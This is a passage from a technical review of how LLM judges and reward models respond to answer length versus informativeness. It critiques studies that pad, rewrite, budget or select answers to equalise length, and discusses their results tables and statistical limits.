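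In the last row, the win rate falls even though entropy rises. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less desirable, for example because they are less consistent. That may well be right, but they did not measure desirability separately from the win rate, so a fall in desirability could explain any case in which more information does not raise the win rate. They explain the copied answers in the same way.

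### Does asking for detail change only the information?

Hu and colleagues say they kept descriptions of desirability out of the concise and detailed prompts. But in the detailed prompt they ask the model to cover all "relevant aspects", and relevance is one of the qualities they had used to raise desirability.

Even without that word, a thorough answer is often better in other ways. If someone asks how to repot a plant, an answer that leaves out watering is shorter and less informative, but it may also fail as instructions. A judge that rejects it might be responding to either problem. People chose the concise answers even less often than GPT-4 did, which suggests that many of those answers were worse.

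The desirability prompts have the opposite problem, because keeping length fixed does not keep useful information fixed. A toxic answer that is half insults has less room for facts, so it may lose partly because it contains less information. Neither set of prompts isolates one part of the formula.

### Do the two parts simply add up?

Hu and colleagues state that adding desirability and information mass is an assumption. Their experiments support the weaker claim that each part matters when the other stays near its usual level. A model that multiplied the two parts would predict the same result.

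If the sum is correct, adding detail should improve quality by the same amount whether the answer is logical or illogical. Testing this would require concise and detailed versions of both logical and illogical answers. A judge might reward extra detail in a logical answer but penalise it in an illogical one, where it adds more faulty reasoning. Hu and colleagues changed logic and detail in separate experiments, so they could not have detected this difference.

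The formula also mixes units, because it adds desirability, which is a probability, to information mass, which is an entropy, with equal weight. Going from 146 to 913 words raised the average entropy by only 0.13, so under the formula a fall of 0.13 in the probability of acceptance would cancel the gain. The researchers probably did not mean it this literally, but without estimated weights the formula cannot predict when a detailed wrong answer will beat a plain correct one.

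### Later evidence

GPT-4 Preview is three years old, so its behaviour may not carry over to current judges. More recent studies still find a preference for longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of an answer to a medical question was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. For medical conversations, the improvement was between 1.66 and 3.00 places. These estimates control for the question, the judge, the answer's position and the model that wrote it, but not for the answer's content. They therefore measure the total effect, *a*α + *b*, and cannot show how much of it is due to added information.

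*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) comes closer to a mediation test, because its analysis of answers to research questions includes both length and a measure of how distinctive each answer's content is. Judges based on the Gemma and Qwen models still strongly preferred longer answers, while a Skywork reward model had almost no such preference. Because the measure captures distinctiveness rather than information, it may miss some of what longer answers add, but the result suggests that *b* is above zero for some judges and near zero for others. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) also points to a direct effect, since models rating search results tended to give lower scores to short passages even when the meaning was preserved.

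*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) endorses Hu and colleagues' decomposition as the best way to understand length bias, but does not test it. Its results are hard to explain with information mass alone. When correct answers to maths problems were made wordier, an older reward model scored them higher, but several newer ones scored them lower. If the newer models reward information, either the extra words added very little of it or a penalty for wordiness outweighed it.

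Zou and colleagues' vision-language results allow another check. If a judge's choices depend only on informativeness, reducing its IB should reduce its LB in proportion. Zou and colleagues gave GPT-4o a reference text to compare the answers with, either GPT-4o's own answer to the question or a corrected combination of the two candidates. The table shows the biases on *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, in percentage points.

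| GPT-4o's reference | IB | LB | LB ÷ IB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 | 32.9 | 0.56 |
| Its own answer | 48.9 | 16.9 | 0.35 |
| Corrected combination | 44.8 | 20.3 | 0.45 |

Both biases fell together, as Hu and colleagues' account would predict, but not in a fixed ratio. With GPT-4o's own answer as the reference, LB should have fallen to about 27 points if it depended only on IB, but it fell to 16.9. The judge and the pairs were the same throughout, so differences between models cannot explain the gap. GPT-4o may also respond to length itself, and the reference may have weakened that response too. Or the reference may have mattered most in pairs where one answer was much more informative than the other, and IB does not measure the size of that difference.

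## Does length still sway judges when no information is added?

Hu and colleagues argue that judges prefer long answers only for their content. If so, *b*, the effect of an extra word, should be close to zero. The equal-information test measures *b* directly by comparing answers that make the same points at different lengths.

Researchers have run several versions of this test, all on text. In each one, a language model writes the extra words, so the results are reliable only to the extent that those words add no information.

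### The repetitive-list test

Zheng and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2023. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and inserted the reworded list before the original. A judge failed if it preferred the lengthened answer.

Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). With so few answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%, but the gap between the judges is far too large to be due to chance. All the judges declared ties when the two answers were identical, so the two weaker judges were able to declare them.

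The added text gave almost no new information, because every point in it was already in the original list. But a judge might count five points stated twice as ten different points. This error would still give a positive *b* in the formula, because the answer contains no extra facts. Someone who thinks length bias is a special case of informativeness bias could reply that the judge rewards information but measures it badly.

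The test counts only wins for the longer answer, so a judge that always declares a tie gets the same score as one that always prefers the original. GPT-4 may have ignored the repetition, or it may have penalized it, as GPT-4 Preview seemed to when Hu and colleagues gave it answers copied three times.

### Expansion and truncation pairs

Soumik designed a test that can detect a preference for either longer or shorter answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and following instructions. It also wrote an expanded version of each answer that added no new facts. The originals averaged 64 words and the expanded versions 178.

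Five judges compared the two versions and could declare a tie, which is the right verdict if the extra words add no information. A judge's score is the share of pairs where it picked the longer answer minus the share where it picked the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to 1.

Another 25 pairs each contain a full answer and the same answer cut off at the end of a sentence, at about 40% of its length. The full answers average 485 words. Here the longer answer is more complete, so a good judge should pick it.

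The table gives results for three prompts. The minimal prompt asks only for a verdict and a reason. The second requires step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The third adds scores on five criteria, including completeness and depth of reasoning, and repeats each comparison with the answers in the opposite order.

| Judge | Expansion score, minimal prompt | Expansion score, step-by-step | Expansion score, step-by-step with criteria | Truncation accuracy, minimal prompt |
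|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 1.00 |

With the minimal prompt, Llama and both Gemini models preferred the longer answers, GPT-4o had almost no preference, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones. The table contradicts one passage of the paper, which states that all the models preferred the shorter answers. That passage probably dates from an earlier version, which scored verdicts by the position of the answers rather than by their length.

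All five judges did well on the truncation pairs, but so would a judge that always picks the longer text. High truncation accuracy is therefore not evidence that Llama and Gemini recognise content. It is more informative for GPT-4o and Claude. As the special-case view predicts, these two judges, when given the minimal prompt, preferred longer answers if the extra text had content and showed no clear preference if it was mostly filler.

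The samples are small, and a score from 50 pairs has a margin of error of up to about 0.28, depending on how many verdicts are ties. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly above zero, the score for Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline, and the scores for GPT-4o and Claude are not reliably different from zero. Llama's truncation accuracy of 0.88 comes from 22 correct verdicts out of 25, so its true accuracy could be as low as 0.70.

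A more serious problem is that in 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the "expanded" version was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and counted the original as the longer answer. But if Gemini 2.5 Flash shortened an answer by leaving something out, the longer answer in that pair is also more informative.

A judge with no preference for length would score 16/50, or +0.32, if it picked the original in all 16 of these pairs and declared a tie in the other 34. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of +0.24 could therefore come entirely from the 16 pairs. Llama's score of +0.44 means that longer answers had 22 more wins than shorter ones, so even in this worst case they would lead by six wins in the other 34 pairs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lead would be four. These margins are small, but the worst case is unlikely.

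The padding in the other 34 pairs may also have been informative. Elaboration without new facts can still include explanation, which Zou and colleagues count as informativeness, and in creative writing it is hard to say what counts as a new fact. Soumik describes the added text as mostly filler but does not report having people check that.

Formatting might also explain some of the preference for longer answers, if those answers had more headings and bullet points. In a separate test, four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with these features to the same content in plain prose. Formatting is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Claude preferred formatted answers nearly as strongly as the Gemini models did but did not favour the longer answers.

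The expansion score depended heavily on the prompt. Averaged over the five judges, it rose from 0.18 with the minimal prompt to 0.30 with step-by-step analysis and 0.33 with the criteria added. Judges that have to score completeness and depth may well give credit for elaboration, but this can't explain the rise with the step-by-step prompt, which had no such criteria. Claude's score may have risen because it declared fewer ties, since step-by-step analysis cut its ties from 24% to 4% on a separate set of 400 comparisons. That can't explain the larger shift in GPT-4o, whose ties became more common.

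The rise is also evidence against the idea that judges simply mistake filler for information. If they did, careful analysis should have exposed the repetition and weakened their preference for longer answers. The preference did not weaken for any of the five judges, although analysis may also have led them to find merit in the elaboration.

### Padding only the wrong answer

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning. They tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model that can give a verdict immediately or write out its reasoning first. They took answer pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is known to be better, and padded only the worse answer, so a judge that favours length should make more mistakes.

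The padding instructions were the strictest in any of these studies. They required relevant but redundant sentences and prohibited new information. Jayarao and colleagues do not report checking whether the model that wrote the padding followed them.

The average score on padded pairs was 73.9 without written reasoning and 83.5 with it. The text describes this score as consistency, but the table caption refers to accuracy, so it is unclear which one the numbers measure. If the score is consistency, meaning the share of verdicts that stayed the same, it does not show whether the changed verdicts moved toward or away from the padded answer.

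If it is accuracy, we can compare it with the model's accuracy on ordinary pairs from the same two categories. The table gives both as percentages.

| Qwen3-4B | Difficult chat, ordinary | Difficult chat, padded | Reasoning, ordinary | Reasoning, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without written reasoning | 60.1 | 59.5 | 77.1 | 88.3 |
| With written reasoning | 78.8 | 71.9 | 96.1 | 95.1 |

On this reading, padding the wrong answer barely affected the model without written reasoning on difficult chat questions, and its accuracy on reasoning problems was higher with padding. The version with written reasoning lost about seven points on difficult chat questions but was still more accurate overall. These comparisons are rough because the padded pairs were a different sample from the ordinary ones. Still, the version with written reasoning may score higher more because it is better at recognising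 the right answer than because length affects it less.

This would also reconcile the result with Soumik's. Reasoning helps a judge find the right answer when there is one, so the judge relies less on other cues. But if two answers are equally good, reasoning can't identify a better one, and any preference for length can still decide the verdict.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Reward models score one answer at a time, so researchers can measure how much a score changes when an answer gets longer. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) presents a method to estimate how much the score would change, on average, if an answer became longer and nothing else changed.

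The simplest way to estimate the effect of length is to subtract the average score of short answers from that of long ones. But long answers may differ in other ways. If the people who write them also make fewer mistakes, the difference in scores will include the effect of the mistakes.

Reber and colleagues took another approach, telling GPT-4o to make each answer longer or shorter "but change *nothing* else". GPT-4o also made other changes, such as correcting typos, so comparing the original with the rewritten version measures the effect of those changes as well as the effect of length.

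Their solution is to have GPT-4o rewrite the answer again, back to its original length category. A short answer becomes long and then short again. GPT-4o has now tidied both the long version and the new short version, so comparing those two removes the effect of tidying. If τ is the effect of length and *c* is the effect of tidying, then on average

long version − original = τ + *c*

long version − new short version = (τ + *c*) − *c* = τ

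If an answer starts out long, GPT-4o shortens it and then lengthens the shortened version. The comparison is again between the two rewrites. The final estimate is the average over all the answers.

In one example, they tested whether starting a film review with a vowel changes a reward model's score, which it presumably should not. The original review started with "It", was full of typos, and scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with "It" again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero.

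The method also worked when tested on length. Reber and colleagues treated a program that detects positive sentiment as a reward model, since length should have little effect on its scores. As they selected film reviews to make the positive ones more likely to be long, the simple comparison showed a growing effect of length, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

#### The assumptions

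Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is correct on average under two main assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must follow the same distribution whether GPT-4o lengthens or shortens an answer. Their effect on the score must also not depend on the answer's length, so that correcting a typo raises the score as much in a long answer as in a short one.

GPT-4o plausibly corrects typos equally often when it lengthens an answer and when it shortens one, so the effects of those corrections should cancel out. But it may also add facts or explanation to make an answer longer and cut them to make it shorter. If so, the estimate includes the effect of information as well as the effect of length.

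If the new short version keeps whatever information the long version added, that information favours neither version. This seems to have happened in some of the published examples. One answer listed "smaller form factors" as an advantage of solid-state drives. After GPT-4o had lengthened and then shortened it, the answer also explained that small drives suit compact devices. Lengthening had added information, but at least some of it was in both of the versions compared.

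In another example, the question was why shaking your limbs after stretching feels good. The original answer had about 70 words and scored 0.113. The longer version mostly spelled out the same explanation in about 117 words and scored 0.127. The new short version gave the explanation in 56 words and scored 0.138. Comparing the original with the longer version suggests that the reward model scores longer answers higher, but comparing the two rewritten versions suggests the opposite.

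#### The results for length

Reber and colleagues found much larger length effects with the simple comparison than with the double rewrite across the reward models they tested. They conclude that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons. One model's developers had tried to remove length bias and other faults from an earlier model, but they reduced length bias less than the simple comparison suggested.

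Their charts do not give exact values, but they also published scores for eight randomly chosen answers to everyday questions. The table shows the average scores from ArmoRM, one of the reward models.

| Starting point | Original | After first rewrite | After second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four short answers | 0.109 (short) | 0.138 (long) | 0.134 (short) |
| Four long answers | 0.123 (long) | 0.114 (short) | 0.114 (long) |

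For these eight answers, the simple comparison gives a length effect of 0.014 and a single rewrite gives 0.019, but the double rewrite gives only 0.002. Lengthening the short answers raised their scores by 0.029, and shortening them again lowered the scores by only 0.004, so most of the gain did not come from length. Shortening the long answers lowered their scores, and lengthening them again did not reverse the drop, perhaps because the first rewrite removed content that the second could not restore. Eight answers are far too few to be sure, but the pattern fits a reward model that responds much more to content and tidiness than to length.

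### Longer solutions to maths problems

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a correct solution, an incorrect one and a wordier version of the correct one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the wordier versions 477. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

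| Reward model | Original correct solution | Wordier correct solution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about the same length. It preferred the correct solution only when it was much longer. The other four did worse when the correct solution was longer. Their developers had trained them on data chosen to discourage a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues argue that this training overcorrected.

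The instructions for the wordier solutions asked for more explanation, thorough detail on each step and additional context, so those solutions were also more informative in Zou and colleagues' sense. DeBERTa's result therefore cannot show whether the model preferred the length or the explanation.

A lack of new information cannot explain the lower scores from the newer models, so a penalty for wordiness is the likelier cause. However, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote the wordier solutions and may have introduced mistakes, for which a reward model would be right to lower the score. Fein and colleagues checked the original solutions for correctness but do not report checking the wordier ones.

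Their other results support the warning about simple comparisons. On a general benchmark, the four newer models gave higher scores to longer answers, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. These correlations suggest the usual length bias, yet making a correct maths solution longer lowered the models' accuracy. Across many answers to the same question, the correlation between length and score averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value for all five models. Much of the larger correlation may therefore come from differences between questions or in answer quality.

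### Which judges prefer length alone?

The table sorts the judges and reward models by how they responded to added text, and notes how empty that text was.

| Response to longer text | Judge or reward model | Was the added text empty? |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred it | Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 | Nearly, a reworded list |
| Preferred it | Llama 3.3-70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mostly, but some pairs were faulty |
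| Probably preferred it | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly, but the faulty pairs could explain the result |
| Preferred it | DeBERTa | No, it added explanation |
| Depended on the prompt | GPT-4o | Mostly, but some pairs were faulty |
| No clear preference | Claude Sonnet 4 | Mostly, but some pairs were faulty |
| Rarely preferred it | GPT-4 (2023) | Nearly, a reworded list |
| Little effect in eight examples | ArmoRM | Sometimes |
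| Scored it lower | Three Skywork models, AllenAI-Llama-8B | No, it added explanation |
| Unclear | Qwen3-4B | Probably |

Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 show the clearest preference for length alone, because they chose the longer answer almost every time even though the added text contained almost no information. Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro probably have a weaker form of the same preference. For these judges *b* is above zero, so length bias cannot be just a special case of informativeness bias.

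The special-case view fits Claude Sonnet 4 better, and it fits GPT-4o with a minimal prompt. It does not fit the newer reward models if the wordier maths solutions were sound, because those models scored longer answers lower even when those answers explained more. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and changing the prompt alone can create a preference for length, as it did in GPT-4o. To find out whether a current judge prefers longer answers, a developer would need to test it with the prompt it will use in practice.

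## How are candidate answers made equal in length?

Two ordinary answers rarely have the same length but different amounts of information, so researchers have to produce such pairs for the equal-length test. They pad the shorter answer, choose a competing answer of similar length, have models write to a word limit, or discard pairs whose lengths differ too much.

### Padding the shorter answer

Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer with repetition and extra wording but no new information, then kept only pairs whose lengths differed by five words or fewer.

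If GPT-4o follows these instructions, it lengthens one answer without changing the information in either, as the equal-length test requires. But the padded answer also becomes repetitive, which can distort informativeness bias (IB) in a predictable direction.

The less informative answer is usually the shorter one, so it is usually the one that GPT-4o pads. In an informativeness-driven pair, people rejected that answer, so a judge that penalizes repetition will be right more often after padding. In a correctness-driven pair, people preferred it, so the same judge will be wrong more often. Both changes raise IB, so some of the bias that remains after padding could come from the judge penalizing repetition.

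Padding can also change an answer's style. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* contains answers from six models, and GPT-4o's additions make a padded LLaVA answer read partly like GPT-4o, which is itself one of the judges. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* tries to avoid this problem when padding answers from another benchmark, JudgeBench, by using GPT-4o, which wrote the original answers.

They also warn that rewriting an answer can invalidate its human label, because people judged the original text. They therefore pad existing pairs only if the same model wrote both answers and the label is objective. Zou and colleagues' pairs from *MLLM-as-a-Judge* meet neither condition. Most of the labels are probably still valid, since an answer that invents a park's name is still wrong after the other answer is padded. The risk is greater when both answers are correct and people chose the clearer one, because padding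 could reverse that choice. Zou and colleagues do not report asking people to judge the padded pairs again.

### Matching the reference answer

AlpacaEval's reference answers average 364 words, whatever the length of the test answer. Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca so that the reference's length would vary with the test answer's.

They divided the range up to 1,000 words, where most AlpacaEval answers fall, into five bands of 200 words, and GPT-4 answered the instructions at a length in each band. To evaluate a model, they count the words in its answer and compare it with the reference from the same band. A 150-word answer is compared with a reference of up to 200 words, and a 450-word answer with one of 400 to 600.

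This method leaves the test answer unchanged and discards no pairs, but it changes the strength of the reference answer. The earlier win rates show that references in the second band are much stronger than those in the first, so a model that lengthens an answer from 195 to 205 words faces a much harder comparison. Crossing 800 words makes the comparison slightly easier, because references in the longest band are slightly weaker than those in the band below. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting an answer to a set length may alter its meaning or quality.

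Matching can also hide needless length. In one example, the task is to decide whether a tweet is offensive, and the test answer is more than 575 words long. GPT-4 preferred it to the usual reference, which is much shorter, while people preferred the reference. With a reference of similar length, GPT-4 and people chose the same answer. But the task hardly needs a long answer, and a model isn't penalized for writing one when the reference is just as long.

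Hu and colleagues used AdapAlpaca to test whether preference training improves answers or only makes them longer. They evaluated TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The table gives win rates in per cent and the gain in percentage points.

| Model size | Average length | AlpacaEval win rate | AdapAlpaca win rate |
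|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.60 → 8.33 (+4.73) | 5.84 → 9.04 (+3.20) |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.35 → 10.82 (+6.47) | 8.07 → 13.17 (+5.10) |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.34 → 15.67 (+8.33) | 10.94 → 17.90 (+6.96) |

Matching the reference for length removed about a third of the gain for the smallest model and a sixth for the largest. Hu and colleagues conclude that DPO improved the answers but that extra length amplified the gain. The direction of this effect is plausible and is the same at all three model sizes. Its amount is much less certain, because with 805 instructions the margin of error on the difference between two gains could be more than four points.

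The bands may also explain part of the difference. If the lengths in the table are in words, the averages for the two larger models crossed the 200-word boundary during training, so many of their answers would then have been compared with a stronger reference. Matching also left the lengths unequal, since references in the 200–400 band average 355 words, while the trained models averaged around 275.

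### Enforcing a word budget

Zarei and colleagues control length while the model is writing. Each summary has a target of 10% of the article's length and must come within 10% of that target. An 800-word article therefore needs a summary of 72 to 88 words. They use a procedure called Divide-Verify-Refine:

1. The model writes a summary, and a program counts the words.
2. If the count is outside the permitted range, the model receives a message with the count, the target and the difference, and writes another draft.
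3. After five failed drafts, the model starts a new conversation with a stated limit of 80% of the target. Later restarts use 60%. The permitted range stays the same throughout.
4. After 100 failed drafts, the researchers keep the one closest to the target.

Models often missed the length range when they were only asked for a length. The share of first drafts within the range was 60% for GPT-OSS-120b, half for Qwen3-235B, 20% for Kimi-K2 and 7% for GLM-4.5-Air. Some of these failures came from the prompt, which asked for "at most" a given number of words. GLM-4.5-Air's median first draft was 23% of the target length, which satisfies the prompt but is far below the range. With the feedback, all but four of the 800 summaries met the range within 100 attempts, and those four were within 17% of the target.

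Each summary is still written entirely by one model, so none is padded in another model's style. The judges see only finished summaries, so there are no earlier human labels to invalidate. But the facts can change with every draft. When a summary is too short, the model receives a message saying it can add "more important details". Most first drafts were too short, so the procedure probably added facts more often than it removed them. Zou and colleagues, by contrast, instruct GPT-4o not to add facts.

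Zarei and colleagues say that their procedure verifies only length, so summaries of equal length may still cover different information. They checked whether the number of drafts predicted the judges' preferences and found an average correlation of 0.03. Repeated revision therefore probably had little effect on the judges' preferences, but the check cannot show which facts changed.

### Keeping only pairs of similar length

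Researchers can select pairs that are already close in length instead of rewriting answers. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained six models on medical material and compared each model's answers to 516 questions about hypothetical patients with those of the model it started from. To check the effect of length, they recalculated the win rates using only pairs in which the trained model's answer had between 0.8 and 1.25 times as many words as the original model's.

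| Model | Median length ratio, trained to original | Pairs kept, out of 516 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.27 | 217 |
| Apertus-70B | 1.20 | 88 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 2.55 | 50 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 2.37 | 44 |
| Apertus-8B | 2.44 | 42 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 3.93 | 6 |

Selection keeps every answer and label unchanged, but it can leave too little data. With six pairs, the 95% interval for EuroLLM-9B's win rate ran from 25% to 92%. Even 44 pairs give an interval more than three times as wide as 516 would. Few pairs may qualify even when the median ratio is near 1. Apertus-70B's ratio varied so much between questions that only 88 pairs qualified.

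The trained version of EuroLLM-9B wrote the longer answer to 99% of the questions, so the few surviving pairs, in which the two versions wrote similar amounts, are also unlikely to be typical.

Selecting answers of similar length is easier when researchers can generate many of them. *SERL* (2025) describes a training method in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and judges them against each other. Only comparisons between answers of sufficiently similar length count toward the reward. The method also gives shorter winners a larger reward, so it encourages brevity as well as removing an advantage for length.

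### One pair, three treatments

An invented example shows how much the choice of method matters. A photograph shows two green apples, a bread knife with a black handle, a white plate and a folded napkin. The question asks what is on the table. The correct answer has 12 words:

"There are two green apples and a bread knife on the table."

The wrong answer has 40:

"The table holds three red apples, a bread knife with a black handle, a white plate and a folded napkin, so it looks very much as if somebody is going to come along and make lunch there before too long."

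If each object, number, colour or other detail counts as one claim, the correct answer makes four claims and the wrong one makes ten. Two of the ten are false, because there are not three apples and the apples are not red.

Padding the correct answer to 40 words might give this sentence, which still contains only four claims: "There are two green apples on the table, and there is also a bread knife on the table, so what we can see on the table is two green apples and, along with the two green apples, a bread knife."

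A 12-word version of the wrong answer could keep all ten claims: "Three red apples, black-handled bread knife, white plate, folded napkin; lunch imminent." It could also drop most of them: "The table holds apples, a bread knife, a plate and a napkin."

| Treatment | Correct answer: words, claims, claims per word | Wrong answer: words, claims, claims per word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 4, 0.33 | 40, 10, 0.25 |
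| Padding | 40, 4, 0.10 | 40, 10, 0.25 |
| Compression, all claims kept | 12, 4, 0.33 | 12, 10, 0.83 |
| Compression, details dropped | 12, 4, 0.33 | 12, 4, 0.33 |
| Selection | Discarded | Discarded |

Padding and the careful compression both preserve the six-claim difference between the answers, so both are valid equal-length tests. However, padding makes the correct answer tedious, with less than half as much information per word as the wrong one. Compression turns the wrong answer into a list of fragments with two and a half times as much information per word as the correct one. A judge that responds to density or fluency might therefore treat the two pairs differently.

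The looser compression removes both false claims and the difference in information that the test is supposed to measure. The "wrong" answer is now true and arguably more complete, yet a judge that picks it would still count as mistaken. Soumik instead shortened answers by cutting off the end, which here would remove the true details about the plate and napkin but keep the errors about the apples.

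Selection would discard this pair because one answer is more than three times as long as the other. But pairs like this, with a short correct answer and a long, detailed, wrong one, are the kind that reveal informativeness bias. Since more informative answers tend to be longer, selection will often remove the pairs that differ most in information. The bias could then look smaller even if the judge's preferences had not changed.

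### Words, tokens and tolerances

Two answers can be the same length in characters but differ in tokens or words. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also compared their trained Gemma model with MedGemma-27B, a medical model built on the same base. The trained model's answers averaged 5,533 characters and MedGemma's averaged 5,478, a difference of 1%. But the trained model's answers were typically 11% longer in tokens than MedGemma's answers to the same questions, and the median difference in words was 12%.

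Tokens are closer to what a judge processes, but models divide text into tokens differently, so a pair can be equal for one judge and unequal for another. Word counts don't depend on the judge, and people can check them easily, but a program might count "black-handled" as one word or two, and word counts mean little for formulas or code. Prompts should at least use one unit consistently. Hu and colleagues' prompt tells GPT-4 to pay attention to the "token range" but gives the limits in words, although the average length still fell inside every band.

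Researchers also have to decide how much two answers can differ in length and still count as equal. The table shows what lengths each rule permits for the second answer if the first has 20 words or 300.

| Rule | Other answer, if one has 20 words | Other answer, if one has 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 words | 15–25 | 295–305 |
| Word ratio of 0.8 to 1.25 | 16–25 | 240–375 |
| Within 10% of a shared target, with the first answer on target | 18–22 | 270–330 |
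| Same 200-word band | Up to 200 | 200–400 |

A fixed tolerance of five words is stricter for long answers than for short ones, since a 20-word answer can be paired with one 25% longer. A ratio allows the same relative difference at any length, but for a 300-word answer that means up to 75 extra words, enough for several new facts. Bands are the loosest rule for short answers, because a 20-word answer can be compared with a reference nearly ten times as long.

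The better rule depends on how judges respond to length. If each extra word adds the same amount to a judge's preference, as in the earlier formula with *b*, a fixed tolerance limits the effect equally for every pair. If judges respond to relative length, a ratio does this better. Nobody knows in advance how a given judge responds, so a cautious study would require pairs to satisfy both rules, though this would exclude more pairs.

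### Checks to report

Four results would let readers judge whether an equalisation worked:

- The number of surviving pairs in each subset. Losing mostly difficult pairs from one subset would change IB.
- The remaining difference in length, including its direction. If GPT-4o usually stops padding a few words early, the richer answer will still usually be the longer one.
- Facts added or lost. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a useful model for this check, a measure called ConCISE. It compresses an answer in several ways and asks a language model to verify that the meaning and the named entities survive. A similar check on a padded answer would look for claims that were not in the original. People should also judge a sample of the rewritten pairs again, to confirm that their preferences have not changed.
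- Length bias (LB) after equalisation.

Zou and colleagues give the five-word threshold but do not report how many pairs survived, whether GPT-4o added facts, or the LB that remained.

Once two answers are nearly equal in length, an LB near zero confirms only that little length difference remains. The judge may still prefer long answers, but a difference of two or three words is too small to sway most judges. Researchers could group the pairs by which answer was longer before equalisation. If a judge is still more accurate when people preferred the originally longer answer, current length cannot be the reason, so the judge must be responding to the information in the answers, the padding or some other difference between them.

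## How much bias remains once lengths are equal?

Zou and colleagues padded the shorter answers, discarded pairs whose lengths still differed by more than five words, and measured informativeness bias (IB) again in four judges. The table shows IB in percentage points before and after this change, and the drop as a share of the original score.

| Judge | *MLLM-as-a-Judge* | Fall | *VL-RewardBench* | Fall |
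|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 → 44.6 | 24% | 58.6 → 45.5 | 22% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 40.6 → 33.7 | 17% | 31.6 → 26.0 | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 52.9 → 40.2 | 24% | 55.4 → 39.1 | 29% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 → 36.7 | 39% | 60.6 → 42.3 | 30% |

Between 61% and 83% of the bias remained. Every judge was still at least 26 points more accurate when people had preferred the more informative answer.

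LLaVA-1.6-34B had the highest IB on both benchmarks before lengths were equalised, but GPT-4o had the highest afterwards. Much of LLaVA's apparent preference for informative answers may therefore have been a preference for longer ones.

The earlier model assumes that a judge verifies some pairs and guesses at the rest. If GPT-4o verified as many pairs after equalisation as before, the model implies that the rate at which it chose the richer answer when guessing fell from about 83% to about 75%. This assumption cannot be checked because Zou and colleagues report only IB after equalisation, not the accuracy in each subset.

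### Which pairs survived?

The number of pairs left is also unknown, but chance is unlikely to explain the remaining bias on *MLLM-as-a-Judge*. Even if only a tenth of its 7,756 pairs were left, GPT-4o's score of 44.6 would have a margin of error of only about seven points. The smaller falls are less certain. *VL-RewardBench* started with only 1,247 pairs, so Gemini's fall of 5.6 points there might be due to chance.

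Selection bias is a bigger concern. Answers that are already close in length are the easiest to pad to within five words of each other, and such pairs may have had a lower informativeness bias before padding.

Suppose GPT-4o's IB was 30 on pairs of similar length and 70 on the rest. If similar-length pairs made up 27.5% of the benchmark, the overall score would be about 59, which matches the actual score. If they made up half of the pairs that remained after padding, the score would fall to about 50 even if padding changed no verdicts. Zou and colleagues could rule this out by recalculating IB on only the remaining pairs, using the unpadded answers.

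### Does a dislike of padding explain what remains?

Besides the dislike of repetition, which raises the remaining IB, padding can introduce an error in the other direction. If GPT-4o slipped facts into the padding, the richer answer's lead in facts will shrink. In terms of the earlier formula, the judge's leaning toward the richer answer after padding is

*a* × (extra facts − facts added by padding) + *c*

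where *c* is the effect of the dislike. The fall in IB has the opposite errors, because a dislike of repetition hides part of the effect of length, while added facts exaggerate it.

GPT-4o can easily add facts when it lengthens an answer. For example, changing "The park's name cannot be seen" to "The park's name cannot be seen because there is no sign on the bench" adds an explanation, which counts as richness.

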